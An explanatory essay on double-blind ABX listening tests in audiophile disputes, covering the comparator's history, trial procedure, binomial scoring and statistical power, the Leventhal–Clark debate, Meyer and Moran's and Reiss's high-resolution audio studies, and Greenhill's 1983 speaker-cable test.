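# Double-blind ABX listening tests in audiophile disputes, and blinded comparison of AI models

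## How an ABX listening test works

An ABX test measures discrimination, the ability to tell two things apart regardless of preference. A listener hears two known sources, A and B, and a hidden source, X, and says whether X is A or B. Audio engineers and hobbyists use the test when somebody claims to hear a difference between two amplifiers, cables or recordings and somebody else doubts it. People who compare AI models with the names removed face a similar problem, and some of their methods resemble the ABX test.

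Some listeners report large differences between amplifiers, or between cables, that measure almost alike. Others hold that listeners hear these differences because they expect to, knowing which component is playing and what it cost. In response to this split, Lipshitz and Vanderkooy (1981), of the University of Waterloo in Canada, set out what a listening test would need to convince other people. The experimenters must be competent enough to avoid technical faults, and they must remove simple differences, such as loudness and tonal balance, before drawing conclusions about subtler ones. The listener's task should be easy to state, ideally just telling two components apart, and the test should be blind, preferably double-blind. Lipshitz and Vanderkooy also put the burden of proof on anyone with a new hypothesis about such tests, and thought that this alone would dispose of most criticism of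 the controlled tests already published. That seems a little hasty, because a critic can be right that a test was too insensitive without having run a better one.

### From Bell Labs to a Michigan audio club

The name dates from 1950, when W. A. Munson and Mark Gardner of Bell Labs published a paper on standardizing auditory tests. In their test, the listener heard three signals in the order A, B, X and judged whether X was more like A or B. To find the threshold of hearing, they used silence for A, the signal for B, and either one for X.

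The hi-fi version of the test began with an argument at a Michigan audio club meeting in November 1976. Members disagreed about whether amplifiers differ audibly, but agreed that a double-blind test could settle it. On 7 May 1977, Arny Krueger presented his design for a switching device and the club ran its first three tests. In *ABX Double Blind Comparator*, Carlstrom credits the invention jointly to Krueger and Bern Muller, who had argued against him. Carlstrom was one of six partners who ran a company based on the device from 1980 to 1987.

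Another partner, David Clark, gave the standard account in *High-Resolution Subjective Testing Using a Double-Blind Comparator* (Clark, 1982), which described the controller, proposed standards for matching the sources and summarized the results so far. He also recalled two early mistakes. At first the club had a single button that picked one of the components at random, and listeners struggled to name it because they had no known A and B to go back to. Three interlocked buttons, for A, B and X, solved that. The relay then turned out to make an audible gap whenever it changed components. A listener who switched from A to X heard the gap only if X was B, so anyone who noticed could have scored perfectly even with two identical amplifiers. Adding a 50-millisecond dropout to every button press, whether or not the component changed, fixed this.

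People on both sides of the dispute welcomed the device. J. Gordon Holt, who founded the magazine Stereophile and championed reviewing by ear, reviewed it in 1982. In Stereophile's *The Truth Should Out*, he called it the most significant contribution to audio in years and hoped it would prove that at least some of what perfectionists complained of was real. In 1987 he wrote in Stereophile that when listeners in amplifier tests heard no differences, he usually thought that he would have heard them. He admitted that he could say so "with supreme confidence" because he had never taken part in such a test. He first did so a few weeks before writing, when Bob Carver visited Santa Fe in response to the magazine's report on his M1.0t amplifier, which Carver claimed sounded identical to a well-known tube amplifier.

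### One trial, step by step

Meyer (1990), in *ABX*, demonstrated the procedure to the Boston Audio Society. When the operator turns the comparator on, it randomly assigns X to A or B for each of the 100 numbers on a two-digit display. The display shows trial 01. The listener presses A to hear component A, B to hear component B, and X to hear one of the two without being told which. X stays the same for the whole trial. The listener can switch among the three in any order, as often as he likes, and then writes "A" or "B" on a score sheet. The sheet has no box for "can't tell", so a listener who hears no difference has to guess, and every trial ends in a right or wrong answer.

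He then presses a button to move to trial 02, where X may be the same component as before or the other one. Nobody in the room knows which one it is. After the last trial, the operator puts the comparator into answer mode and goes back through the trials. For each trial, the X light comes on with either the A or B light, showing which component X was, and the listener checks this against the sheet.

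Since each assignment is independent, the same component can be X many times in a row, and people find this hard to accept. Meyer described a workshop where the box produced a string of trials in which X was B. On one difficult trial, many in the audience answered A, apparently because they thought an A was due.

The original ABX hardware has long been off the market, but the test can be run without it. The music player foobar2000 runs ABX trials on audio files. Yaniger's *Testing One, Two, Three*, an article for people who build their own equipment, describes a home-made box for comparing a $300 capacitor with a $1 one. Two positions on its rotary switch connected the known capacitors. He wired each of the other twelve positions to one of the two capacitors, chosen by coin flip. He listened for a week and got 7 of the 12 right.

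### What the precautions are for

A single-blind test hides the identity of X from the listener but not from the person running the test, who can give it away without meaning to. Yaniger's example is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by pawing the ground. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was picking up cues from people, because he failed when he wore blinders or when the questioner did not know the answer. Yaniger also gave cues to his wife, who used to remark from the next room that his latest modification sounded better. He took this for unbiased confirmation until one evening he changed nothing, played the two records he always used for evaluation, and got the same compliment. She could tell from his choice of records that he was hoping for one. In a double-blind test, nobody in the room with the listener knows what X is. A comparator ensures this automatically,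 but an assistant who swaps cables by hand has to leave the room before the listener comes back.

Equipment can also reveal the answer, and double-blinding doesn't prevent this. Meyer once identified X ten times out of ten with no music playing, by the slightly different clunk each relay made. An early review in Stereophile pointed out that a noisier preamplifier can be recognized by its hiss, and that a small direct current at a component's output makes a click when it is switched in. A human assistant can reveal the answer by taking ten seconds when there is nothing to change and two minutes when there is; Yaniger's remedy is to unplug and reconnect every time. Burstein (1990), in *By the Numbers*, a guide to the statistics for readers of Audio magazine, treats all of these as failures of validity. A listener who identifies an amplifier by its click every time gives consistent answers,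 but they don't show whether he can hear a difference in the music, and no statistical treatment of the score can correct that.

Loudness is the most misleading cue because it is a real difference in sound. According to Yaniger, people rarely hear a difference of less than one decibel (about 12 per cent in voltage) as a change in volume. Instead, they hear the louder source as "clearer" or "more open", and some people can detect a difference of 0.1 decibel. If A is half a decibel louder than B, a careful listener may score 16 out of 16 and sincerely report better detail, even though a small volume adjustment would have removed the difference. Level matching, which means setting both sources to equal loudness, prevents this. For components that also differ in tonal balance over a wide range, a sheet from the comparator's manual that Meyer handed out called for matching to within a third of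 a decibel, especially between 2 and 5 kilohertz, where the ear is most sensitive. Meyer wrote in a letter to Stereophile that the comparator came from people who did notice differences and wanted a quicker way to identify them. Once they had carefully matched level and frequency response, they were dismayed to find that many of those differences were inaudible.

Fast switching and training help the listener detect small differences. *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015), the international standard from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, the ITU, warns that long- and medium-term memory for sound is unreliable and recommends a changeover of about 40 milliseconds. In *Flying Blind* (1997), Nousaine describes lending 16 audiophiles a disc each of a Joan Baez song, either clean or with 4 per cent distortion added, to judge at home for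 as long as they liked. Ten judged correctly, a result that guessing could easily produce. The man who kept his disc longest, 13 weeks, wrongly judged it clean. Nousaine then gave him three ABX runs of 16 trials at the same level of distortion. He got 7 right when he played the song straight through, 12 when he repeated a 25-second passage, and all 16 when he repeated a 6-second passage. He was only one listener, and he did the runs in that order within an hour, so practice may explain part of the improvement. But the last score shows that he could hear distortion he had missed during 13 weeks at home.

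An ABX test can accommodate the many reviewers who distrust quick switching and say that differences emerge only over weeks of relaxed listening. Meyer pointed out that nothing prevents a listener from leaving the box on A for a month, on B for the next month and on X for a third.

As evidence for training, Nousaine cites an experiment by Clark and Larry Greenhill in the late 1980s. Members of two audiophile clubs took home a sealed box that either passed the signal untouched or added 2.5 per cent distortion, and they could not reliably tell which kind they had. In a later experiment, subjects trained for 45 minutes, starting with music at a grossly audible 13 per cent distortion, and then used a switch to compare the signals. They reliably heard 2 per cent distortion with music and 0.4 per cent with a pure tone. The later experiment introduced both training and switching, so we cannot tell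 how much each contributed. The ITU standard requires a training phase, which according to the standard can turn some people of low initial ability into experts for the purposes of the test. Because tired listeners get worse, it also limits each session to 10 to 15 trials and requires a rest afterwards at least as long as the session.

### The score

Suppose the listener hears no difference and guesses. Each answer then has probability 1/2 of being right, and the number of right answers in *n* independent trials follows the binomial distribution, like heads in *n* tosses of a coin. The probability of getting *c* or more right is

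$$P(K \ge c) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{k=c}^{n}\binom{n}{k}.$$

A listener who guesses on all 16 trials is equally likely to produce any of 65,536 patterns of right and wrong answers, and 2,517 of these contain 12 or more right answers. The probability of getting at least 12 right by guessing is therefore 0.038, and the probability of getting at least 11 right is 0.105. Experimenters conventionally call a result significant when this probability is 0.05 or less, so a listener needs at least 12 out of 16 to pass. Burstein stresses that the threshold is a matter of judgement, that the tester should fix it beforehand, and that a report should give the actual probability and not merely "significant" or "not significant".

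The share of right answers that a listener needs falls as the test gets longer:

| Trials | Fewest correct to reach 0.05 | Share correct | Probability by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 100% | 0.016 |
| 10 | 9 | 90% | 0.011 |
| 16 | 12 | 75% | 0.038 |
| 24 | 17 | 71% | 0.032 |
| 50 | 32 | 64% | 0.032 |
| 100 | 59 | 59% | 0.044 |

The score needed to show that a listener hears real differences depends on the number of trials. In a run of ten, a guesser gets six or more right 38 per cent of the time. Holt told his readers in 1982 that about 60 per cent right proves a listener is hearing real differences, which is true of 100 trials, the most the comparator could hold.

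The 0.038 is the chance of such a score if the listener was guessing throughout. Burstein describes it as the chance, "so to speak", that the listener was guessing, which is a different quantity. Suppose 100 people claim to hear some very doubtful effect and only one of them can. That person will probably pass, but so will about four of the other 99, by luck, so most of those who passed will have been guessing. Yaniger makes the related point that if 100 people guess through ten trials each, one or two may well get nine or ten right. It is therefore sensible to retest a high scorer picked from a crowd.

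Burstein also shows how to estimate from a score how often the listener hears the difference. Someone who hears it on some trials and guesses on the rest will, on average, get half the guesses right, so the estimated share of trials on which the listener hears it is twice the share correct, minus one. For 12 out of 16 that is 2 × 0.75 − 1, or one half. This estimate is rough, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the listener's long-run rate of correct answers runs from 0.476 to 0.927, which includes both guessing and near-perfect hearing. The chance that a test of a given length will detect a real difference, called its power, is calculated separately.

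Scores varied widely at Meyer's evening session in Boston. All 18 people present identified X when the test was a 3-decibel boost around 3 kilohertz, played with a hissing test noise, and 16 of 17 did when choral music replaced the noise. When Meyer left the equalizer in the circuit but set it flat, 7 of 17 were right. Two trials comparing a Sony digital processor with a direct connection gave 16 right answers out of 30. The binomial formula fits such group sessions only loosely because everyone answers about the same X at the same moment, so a gasp from the next row or a shared hunch that an A is due can influence many answers.

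### Four questions that are easy to confuse

ABX directly tests a claim of discrimination, such as "I can hear the difference between these two cables", and the listener does not have to say what the difference is. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (2022), which considers the same design for pictures, counts this as its main advantage because observers can find the distinguishing attribute for themselves. The drawbacks it lists are that people may focus on an irrelevant feature, have to rely on memory, and may favour answering B when A and B are presented one after the other. This bias cannot inflate an ABX score, because random assignment makes B the right answer only half the time. Wine tasters generally use another discrimination test, the triangle test, in which they pick the odd one out of three unknown samples. A guesser is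 right one time in three, so 9 correct answers out of 16 are enough for significance. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026) uses the triangle test to compare software that cleans up recorded speech.

A same-different test suits the claim "I would notice if you swapped the amplifier". The listener hears two presentations and says whether they were the same. A bias toward one answer can distort the result, since a person who always says "different" catches every real change. Yaniger thinks audiophiles tend to answer "different".

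The claim that one amplifier sounds better than another needs a preference test, because even a perfect ABX score shows only that a listener can tell them apart. A listener who consistently prefers A in blind trials must be able to tell it from B. But an even split among many listeners doesn't show that they can't hear a difference, since all of them may hear it and half may prefer each. Preference can also show in behaviour. For about two months, Yaniger had an electronic coin flip choose between two preamplifiers at the start of every listening session, while hour meters recorded how long he used each. He used one about 15 per cent longer, which he did not consider significant.

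Finally, recognition means identifying which named product is playing. Someone who says "I would know that amplifier anywhere" is claiming to be able to do this, and a fair test would play one unknown source, with no A and B for reference, and have the listener name it. This is usually harder than ABX, and failing at it does not show that two products sound alike. Speech researchers similarly distinguish labelling a sound from telling two sounds apart, and *Examining the Relationship Between Speech Perception, Production Distinctness, and Production Variability* cites early studies in which listeners could distinguish vowels to which they gave the same label. Recognition does not compromise an ABX test, because a listener who identifies an amplifier by its sound has heard a difference, which is all the test checks for. It does undo the blinding in a preference test, because a listener who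 knows which product is playing can choose it for its name rather than its sound.

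## What a failed ABX test does and does not show

A listener who gets 10 out of 16 trials right fails by the usual standard of 12. He may have heard no difference, or he may have heard one on some trials and guessed on the others. Les Leventhal, a psychologist at the University of Manitoba, argued at an Audio Engineering Society convention in October 1985 that tests this short often miss real differences. He repeated the argument for hi-fi readers in Stereophile's *The Highs & Lows of Double-Blind Testing*.

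### How often a short test misses a real difference

A Type 1 error is concluding that a listener hears a difference when he was guessing. A Type 2 error is concluding that a difference is inaudible when the listener can hear it. The 0.05 threshold is meant to keep Type 1 errors rare. It doesn't limit the chance of a Type 2 error, which depends on the number of trials and on how well the listener hears. The test's power is one minus the chance of a Type 2 error.

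Let *p* be the share of trials the listener would get right in an endless run under the same conditions, lucky guesses included. If he needs *c* right out of *n* to pass, the power is the binomial sum with *p* in place of 1/2:

$$\text{power}=\sum_{k=c}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

With 16 trials, a pass mark of 12 and *p* = 0.7, the terms for 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16 right answers add up to 0.45. A listener who is truly right 70 per cent of the time therefore fails more often than he passes. One who is right 60 per cent of the time passes with probability 0.17. Leventhal's table of errors gives these values for the power:

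| Trials | Correct answers needed | Right 60% of the time | Right 70% | Right 80% | Right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 32 | 0.34 | 0.86 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 100 | 59 | 0.62 | 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

A listener who answers correctly on 60 per cent of trials would fail even a 100-trial test more than a third of the time. If he guesses whenever he hears no difference, he hears the difference on only one trial in five. To give him an 80 per cent chance of passing, the tester needs about 160 trials, or eleven sessions at the ITU's limit of 15 trials a session.

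The tester could lower the pass mark instead. Leventhal showed in Stereophile that if 9 correct answers out of 16 are enough to pass, a listener who is right 60 per cent of the time has a 72 per cent chance of passing, up from 17 per cent, but a listener who hears no difference and guesses has a 40 per cent chance. He remarked that most of the 16-trial tests in Audio magazine would have counted as positive with that pass mark.

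Holt had argued that prejudice is more or less ruled out when several reviewers independently describe a component in the same way. Leventhal, who was not siding with the reviewers, answered that they may share a prejudice, such as expecting tube equipment to sound less bright.

### Clark's reply

David Clark, who had helped develop the comparator, replied in August 1986 that he and his colleagues cannot make a Type 2 error because they "never formally conclude that any difference is inaudible" (Leventhal and Clark, 1986). They may offer an informal opinion, or challenge others to prove they can hear the difference.

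Leventhal replied in Stereophile by citing a review that Clark and Larry Greenhill had published in Audio the year before. Greenhill had compared a McIntosh amplifier with another, apparently a Levinson, and scored 10 out of 16. The reviewers wrote that the tests confirmed Clark's belief that well-designed amplifiers "today differ little sonically". That is a conclusion about audibility, formal or not. Leventhal also pointed out that the name of the error makes no difference. If a difference is audible, the risk of a null result, meaning a score too low to be statistically significant, as Greenhill's was, is the same whether the experimenter then declares the difference inaudible, withholds judgement or issues a challenge.

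Clark also argued in Stereophile that the tests are larger than they look, because a listener may switch back and forth more than a thousand times while giving 16 answers. Leventhal replied, correctly, that Clark had calculated significance from the 16 answers and so had to accept the statistical power of a 16-answer test. Switching can still increase that power if it helps the listener hear the difference, because it then raises *p*, the probability of a correct answer.

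Clark also thought that reducing Type 2 errors would lower statistical power, but power by definition rises as those errors become rarer. He may have been thinking of a lower pass mark, which does make positive results less trustworthy. Adding trials doesn't have that drawback, but it tires listeners, and Clark said that qualified listeners were hard to find. Leventhal accepted these limits. He asked only that testers publish a short test's power along with its score, and that anyone hoping to settle whether amplifiers sound alike use a large number of trials.

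Clark wrote that a positive result is useful to every audiophile, whereas nobody cares that certain listeners in a certain room heard no difference. Leventhal thought both kinds of result were equally hard to generalize. Clark's argument is stronger on this point, because a single valid positive result proves that somebody can hear the difference, while even many failed tests can't prove that nobody can.

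Nousaine objected to Leventhal's values of *p*. He wrote to Stereophile that audiophile reviewers describe differences as easy to hear, so they ought to be right about 90 per cent of the time, and at that rate they would fail a 16-trial test less than 2 per cent of the time. Leventhal said he would have reported a confidence interval for such data. For Greenhill's score of 10 out of 16, the 95 per cent interval runs from 35 to 85 per cent. This excludes a success rate of 90 per cent but includes both 80 per cent and the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The score is therefore decent evidence against an obvious difference but no evidence against a slight one, so Leventhal went too far in calling null results from short tests uninterpretable.

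John Atkinson of Stereophile sided with Leventhal. In the last part of the exchange, which is by both men, Atkinson notes that if 300 people each got 10 out of 16, the difference would be beyond dispute. He is right, because 3,000 correct answers out of 4,800 is 17 standard deviations above the average for guessing. He adds that an average of 8 out of 16 would be hard data that no difference was heard. That doesn't follow, because three perfect listeners among 297 guessers would raise the expected total only from 2,400 to 2,424, well within chance variation. To find them, the tester has to look at individual scores, where they would stand out because a guesser gets 16 out of 16 only once in 65,536 attempts on average.

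Atkinson had run blind tests at the British magazine Hi-Fi News & Record Review with up to 300 people, who detected reversed polarity and an added capacitor, among other changes. He credited the positive results to the large number of listeners, and Stereophile later ran an amplifier test with a large crowd at a 1989 show. He also argued that a test must be flawed if it cannot distinguish two products that obviously differ in casual listening. This argument assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether the products sound different. It is also hard to reconcile with Leventhal's point, since 16 trials are plenty to detect an obvious difference.

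### Whether the test itself dulls hearing

Running more trials does not fix a procedure that makes people hear worse. A listener who would be right 90 per cent of the time at home might be right only 60 per cent of the time under test, and the test's statistical power depends on the second figure. Critics blame the stress of being tested, short excerpts and constant switching. Even Meyer, who defended the comparator, accepted that anxiety can raise the threshold of hearing and that the device seems to encourage habitual rapid switching. He wrote that he could never disprove the existence of differences that disappear in blind tests, but he thought the ones that remain were more worth spending money on.

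*The Blind (Mis-) Leading the Blind* (2008), an editorial in the American audiophile magazine *The Absolute Sound*, argues that blind testing fundamentally distorts listening. Its main example is a Swedish Radio test of codecs, the methods that compress music for digital broadcasting. Sixty expert listeners made 20,000 blind evaluations over two years, and in 1991 the broadcaster announced that two codecs were good enough. It then sent a tape to the audio engineer Bart Locanthi, who listened without blinding and noticed a faint tone at 1.5 kilohertz within ten minutes. When he told the Swedish listeners, they immediately heard it too.

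The Swedish case shows that a large blind test can miss an audible tone, but it doesn't show that the blinding was at fault. The listeners heard the tone as soon as they knew what to listen for, so they may have lacked the right training. They could have confirmed Locanthi's discovery in a blind test.

In distortion tests by Clark and Greenhill and then by Nousaine, people at home could not reliably detect distortion that listeners with a switch could hear. These results are a reply to critics who say ABX listeners need more time and comfort. Nousaine's 16 audiophiles had both, since they kept their discs for three weeks on average and used their own systems. Five of the nine people with a distorted disc called it distorted, as did two of the seven with a clean one.

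That makes 10 right out of 16, the same score as Greenhill's, and Leventhal's criticism applies here too. Listeners who were truly right 70 per cent of the time would still fail a test of this size more often than they passed it. The home listeners also had no version they knew to be clean for comparison, and Nousaine forbade them to play another copy on a second machine. We therefore can't tell from his test whether the long wait or the missing reference lowered their scores.

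The switched runs are better evidence. The man who had misjudged his disc after 13 weeks scored 16 out of 16 once he could repeat a six-second passage, so short excerpts and switching did not prevent him from hearing this distortion. But earlier in the same session, also using the switch, he had scored 7 out of 16 on the same distortion while playing the song straight through. If Nousaine had stopped there, he would have had a null result for a difference that the man could learn to hear within the hour. That run is a clear example of a Type 2 error, even though the article was written to defend quick comparison.

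### Using a known difference as a control

A tester can check whether the stress of a test dulls a listener's hearing by adding a difference of known size. Suppose a listener blames stress for failing to tell two cables apart. The tester mixes in trials where the cable stays the same but one source has 2 per cent distortion, a level that Clark's trained subjects could hear. The room, switch and stress are the same for both kinds of trial. If the listener hears the distortion but scores at chance on the cables, the test was sensitive enough to reveal a difference as audible as 2 per cent distortion, and the cables did not produce one. If he misses both, the session doesn't show whether the cables sound different.

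The difference used as a control has to be small. At an engineering workshop in 1984, Meyer tested a box that Bob Carver sold to improve the sound of CDs, using a steady hiss as the signal, and all 124 responses were correct. This shows that people can hear some differences through a comparator, even under the stress of a blind test, but it is little evidence that they can hear faint ones. It also helps if the control resembles the claimed difference, since someone who says that a cable widens the stereo image could fairly object that detecting distortion is a different skill. And the control needs enough trials of its own, or the listener may miss it by bad luck.

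### Meyer and Moran's 554 trials

The best-known large null result concerns high-resolution discs. A CD stores 44,100 samples a second at 16 bits each, so it can carry frequencies up to about 22 kilohertz. Two later formats, SACD and DVD-Audio, can carry higher frequencies and have a lower noise floor, and reviewers said the improvement was easy to hear. Meyer and Moran tested this claim in *Audibility of a CD-Standard A/D/A Loop* (2007) by comparing the output of a high-resolution player with the same output passed through a CD recorder, which converted it to CD quality and back. They matched levels to within 0.1 decibel and used an ABX comparator.

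About 60 members of the Boston Audio Society and many other volunteers, including recording engineers and students, took part over roughly a year. They listened on four systems, one of which had electrostatic loudspeakers and very expensive electronics. They answered correctly in 276 of 554 trials, or 49.8 per cent. The best individual score was 8 out of 10, and two people got 7.

If we treat the trials as independent, 297 correct answers would have been statistically significant. A group that was right 60 per cent of the time would almost certainly have reached that number, and a group that was right 55 per cent of the time would have reached it about three times in four. The 95 per cent interval for the group's true rate runs from 46 to 54 per cent. This is far better evidence than any 16-trial test could give, at least against a difference that most of these people could hear.

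Meyer and Moran also had a partial control. When they turned the volume up by 14 decibels and played no music, two subjects identified the noise of the CD loop ten times out of ten. In a supplement, they add that one of these subjects scored 15 out of 15 at 10 decibels above the standard setting, using the quiet room sound at the start of one disc. So the equipment did pass on a real difference between the formats. But these trials tested faint noise at settings that made music uncomfortably loud, and they don't show how sensitive the listeners were to small differences in music at normal volume.

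Mark Waldrep, a producer of high-resolution recordings, objected in Real HD-Audio's *Meyer and Moran* that the discs were not really high-resolution. He argues that most such discs are transfers of older or limited masters, so the CD loop had nothing to remove. Meyer replied, in a response Waldrep printed, that the formats' champions had promised better timbre and stereo placement in the middle of the frequency range, at normal volume, on the discs people were buying, not only on rare recordings. I think both are right, because the result is strong evidence against what reviewers said about the discs on sale, but much weaker evidence against what the formats could deliver with suitable recordings.

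Apart from any problem with the discs, too few people did well, as Dranove (2010) pointed out in a letter to the journal that published the study. If 55 people guess through ten trials each, about nine of them should get 7 or more right, but only three did. The probability of so few is about 1 per cent. Listeners who were neither audiophiles nor professionals got 30 right out of 87, which is also much worse than guessing. People who can't hear a difference should score around half, so something besides inaudibility may have affected the answers. Meyer and Moran responded that "we did not set out to do a rigorous statistical study".

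They concluded only that the burden of proof had shifted to those who claim an audible difference, and accepted that a different system or a listener with better hearing might reveal one. They also reported that nearly all the high-resolution discs sounded better than most CDs, which they attributed to engineers taking more care over them. Reviewers who praised the discs may have heard a real improvement and mistakenly credited it to the format.

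### Reiss's pooled analysis

*A Meta-Analysis of High Resolution Audio Perceptual Evaluation* (Reiss, 2016) combined 18 experiments, including Meyer and Moran's. In total, more than 400 participants gave 6,736 correct answers in 12,645 trials, or 53.3 per cent. If everyone had been guessing, the chance of a total that high would be about one in ten trillion.

Adding up the trials lets the largest experiments dominate, so Reiss also averaged the experiments' results. He gave each a weight of 1/(SE² + τ²), where SE is the result's standard error and τ² is the estimated variation in the true rate between experiments. For the 17 experiments with suitable data, which left out Meyer and Moran's, the average was 52.7 per cent correct, with a 95 per cent interval from 51.0 to 54.4. Listeners with detailed training did much better. Intagliata's *Human Ears Can Hear Better-Than-CD Quality (Just Barely)*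 puts their score at about 60 per cent.

An ordinary test will rarely detect an effect this small. Someone who is right 53.3 per cent of the time passes a 16-trial test about 7 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for someone who is guessing. A tester would need roughly 1,400 trials for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, and Meyer and Moran's 554 trials gave them slightly less than a 50 per cent chance. Their result is therefore compatible with Reiss's, although people often cite the two against each other.

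In Reiss's comparisons, listeners averaged 57 per cent correct in experiments with excerpts or pauses of 30 seconds or more, and 52 per cent in those with shorter ones. This gives some support to reviewers who complain that short excerpts don't give them enough time, but many of the experiments with long excerpts also included listener training, so the cause is unclear. Some researchers suspect that ABX tests demand too much mental effort, but Reiss found slightly better scores in ABX and similar tests than in same-different tests. That difference was small enough to be due to chance.

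Critics' charge that Reiss picked favourable studies is weak, because he found at least 21 experiments that tested the question directly and left out only three, whose reports lacked usable data. He had more trouble ruling out publication bias, the tendency of small experiments with null results to stay unpublished, because his collection contained few such experiments. Much of this imbalance disappeared when he separated the experiments that included training from those that did not, but he accepted that some bias might remain.

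The source of the surplus matters more. The 18 experiments recorded about 414 more correct answers than guessing would have produced, and 204 of these came from two experiments by Helen Jackson's group. Jackson, Capp and Stuart, who wrote *The Audibility of Typical Digital Audio Filters in a High-Fidelity Playback System* (2014), worked for Meridian Audio, a company with a commercial interest in high-resolution sound. Another 49 came from three experiments that used music reduced to 16 bits without dither, the faint noise that engineers normally add to prevent distortion, so listeners may have heard a fault that a well-made CD wouldn't have. Without these five experiments, listeners were right in 51.6 per cent of 9,777 trials. Guessing would produce a score that high less than once in a thousand attempts, if the trials are independent, but the effect is very small, and a slight flaw in a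 few of the remaining experiments could account for it.

Waldrep objected to this study too, although its conclusion favoured his side. Writing as Dr. AIX in *Perceptual Evaluation of HRA Study Proves Nothing!*, he complained that it defined high resolution loosely and paid too little attention to how the recordings had been made. He then ran his own survey, described in *HD-Audio Survey Update*, in which he sent experienced listeners twenty recordings made in high resolution, along with CD-quality conversions, to compare on their own systems. More than a quarter of respondents answered "No Choice", and Waldrep concluded that high resolution brings no perceptible improvement. The "No Choice" option weakens the survey a little, since people who believe they are guessing sometimes score above chance when they have to answer. Still, the survey met his own objection to Meyer and Moran, and he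 accepted a result that went against his business.

Positive results have come from test sounds rather than the music that buyers of the discs wanted to hear. Stereophile's *Hi-Rez Audio Distinguished in Blind Testing* describes ABX tests that Yuki Fukuda and Shunsuke Ishimitsu of Hiroshima City University presented in 2019. Seven listeners, average age 22, compared clicks and white noise at different sampling rates in a room without echoes. All but one comparison gave significant results, and clicks played over loudspeakers gave the clearest. Reiss had warned that playback equipment can turn inaudibly high frequencies into audible distortion, so the listeners may have been hearing that distortion.

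## Speaker cables in the 1983 test and later public challenges

Speaker cables differ in resistance, which a cheap meter can measure. From the resistance of two cables, a tester can calculate how much louder one should sound than the other, and then see whether listeners notice. Laurence Greenhill ran such a test in 1983 for Stereo Review, a hi-fi magazine with about 550,000 readers. Greenhill was also the reviewer who scored 10 out of 16 on a McIntosh amplifier, a result Leventhal later cited against Clark.

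Greenhill was a research psychiatrist and belonged to an audiophile club in the New York suburbs. According to a 2018 editor's note in *Speaker Cables* (1983), Sound & Vision's reprint of his article, he proposed the test himself. Stereo Review's editors took it up hoping to show that expensive cables were a hoax, and David Clark helped plan the procedure.

### Three cables and what they do to the signal

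Greenhill tested 30-foot lengths of three cables: 16-gauge lamp cord from a hardware store, at 30 cents a foot; Monster Cable, the best-known premium brand, at $55 a pair; and 24-gauge wire sold as "loudspeaker cable", at about 3 cents a foot. A higher gauge number means a thinner wire, and Greenhill chose the 24-gauge wire as the worst case, the cable most likely to sound different. Julian Hirsch, the magazine's equipment tester, measured 0.24 ohms for the lamp cord, 0.09 for the Monster Cable and 1.8 for the thin wire, and kept the figures from the listeners until they had finished.

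A cable's resistance *R* is in series with the speaker's impedance *Z*, so the two share the amplifier's voltage, and the level at the speaker drops by

$$\text{loss in decibels}=20\log_{10}\frac{Z+R}{Z}.$$

For an 8-ohm speaker, this gives a loss of 1.76 decibels for the thin wire, 0.26 for the lamp cord and 0.10 for the Monster Cable. Monster Cable should therefore play 0.16 decibels louder than lamp cord and about 1.7 decibels louder than the thin wire.

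Cable resistance also changes the tonal balance, because a speaker's impedance varies with frequency and the cable takes a larger share of the voltage where the impedance is low. With the KEF speakers in the test, the thin wire produced dips of 1.25 decibels at 100, 1,000 and 4,000 hertz. The corresponding variation between lamp cord and Monster Cable was only 0.04 decibel.

### The open session

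The eleven listeners, all male and aged 13 to 60, were mostly experienced audiophiles, and six of them owned expensive cables. Ten expected the "better" cables to improve the bass, the "punchiness" and the frequency response. They first compared the three cables openly, listening to seven pieces of music through each and filling in an eight-page questionnaire.

Monster Cable scored significantly higher than the thin wire in seven of ten categories, and higher than the lamp cord in three. In comments reported by Sound & Vision, panelists described deeper bass, more ambience and a "fuller, lusher sound" from Monster Cable, and said lamp cord sounded "congealed and homogenized".

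Electrical differences, rather than expectation, may explain some of the comments. The thin wire was quieter and altered the tonal balance, and people often hear the louder of two sources as better. The comments on lamp cord are harder to explain this way, since it was only 0.16 decibel quieter.

### The blind results, comparison by comparison

Greenhill used the ABX comparator for the blind part. He ran six comparisons of 15 trials each, using either choral music or pink noise, a steady hiss that contains every audible frequency. He counted 12 or more correct answers out of 15 as a "hit".

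Greenhill matched the levels in one of the six comparisons, using an attenuator ahead of the power amplifier to turn the Monster Cable down to the level of the thin wire. He left the levels unmatched in the other five because, according to Sound & Vision, he wanted to know whether measurable differences become audible when they are large enough, and the loss of level was one of those differences.

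| Cables | Sound | Level difference | Listeners with 12 or more of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monster and 24-gauge | Pink noise | 1.7 dB | 11 of 11 |
| 16-gauge and 24-gauge | Pink noise | 1.5 dB | 11 of 11 |
| Monster and 24-gauge | Pink noise | Matched | 4 of 11 |
| Monster and 16-gauge | Pink noise | 0.16 dB | 3 of 11 |
| Monster and 24-gauge | Choral music | 1.7 dB | 3 of 11 |
| Monster and 16-gauge | Choral music | 0.16 dB | 0 of 11 |

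When listening to noise, all eleven listeners could tell the thin wire from either of the heavier cables, as expected with a level difference of more than 1.5 decibels. When Greenhill matched the levels, seven of them no longer passed. The other four probably heard the dips in frequency response, which lowering the volume equally at all frequencies does not remove. So loudness explained most, but not all, of what made the thin wire easy to identify.

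The comparison that mattered most to the magazine's readers was Monster Cable against lamp cord. Three listeners out of 11 may sound like luck, so it is worth working out the odds. Of the 32,768 possible patterns of right and wrong answers in 15 trials, 576 contain 12 or more right answers, so a single guesser gets a hit with probability 0.018. The probability that at least three of eleven guessers do so is

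$$\sum_{k=3}^{11}\binom{11}{k}(0.018)^k(0.982)^{11-k}\approx 0.0008,$$

or about one in 1,200. The magazine's own figure was less than 1 in 999. Even if we allow for there being two chances to get such a result, one with noise and one with music, luck is a poor explanation. At least one of these listeners almost certainly heard a difference between Monster Cable and lamp cord.

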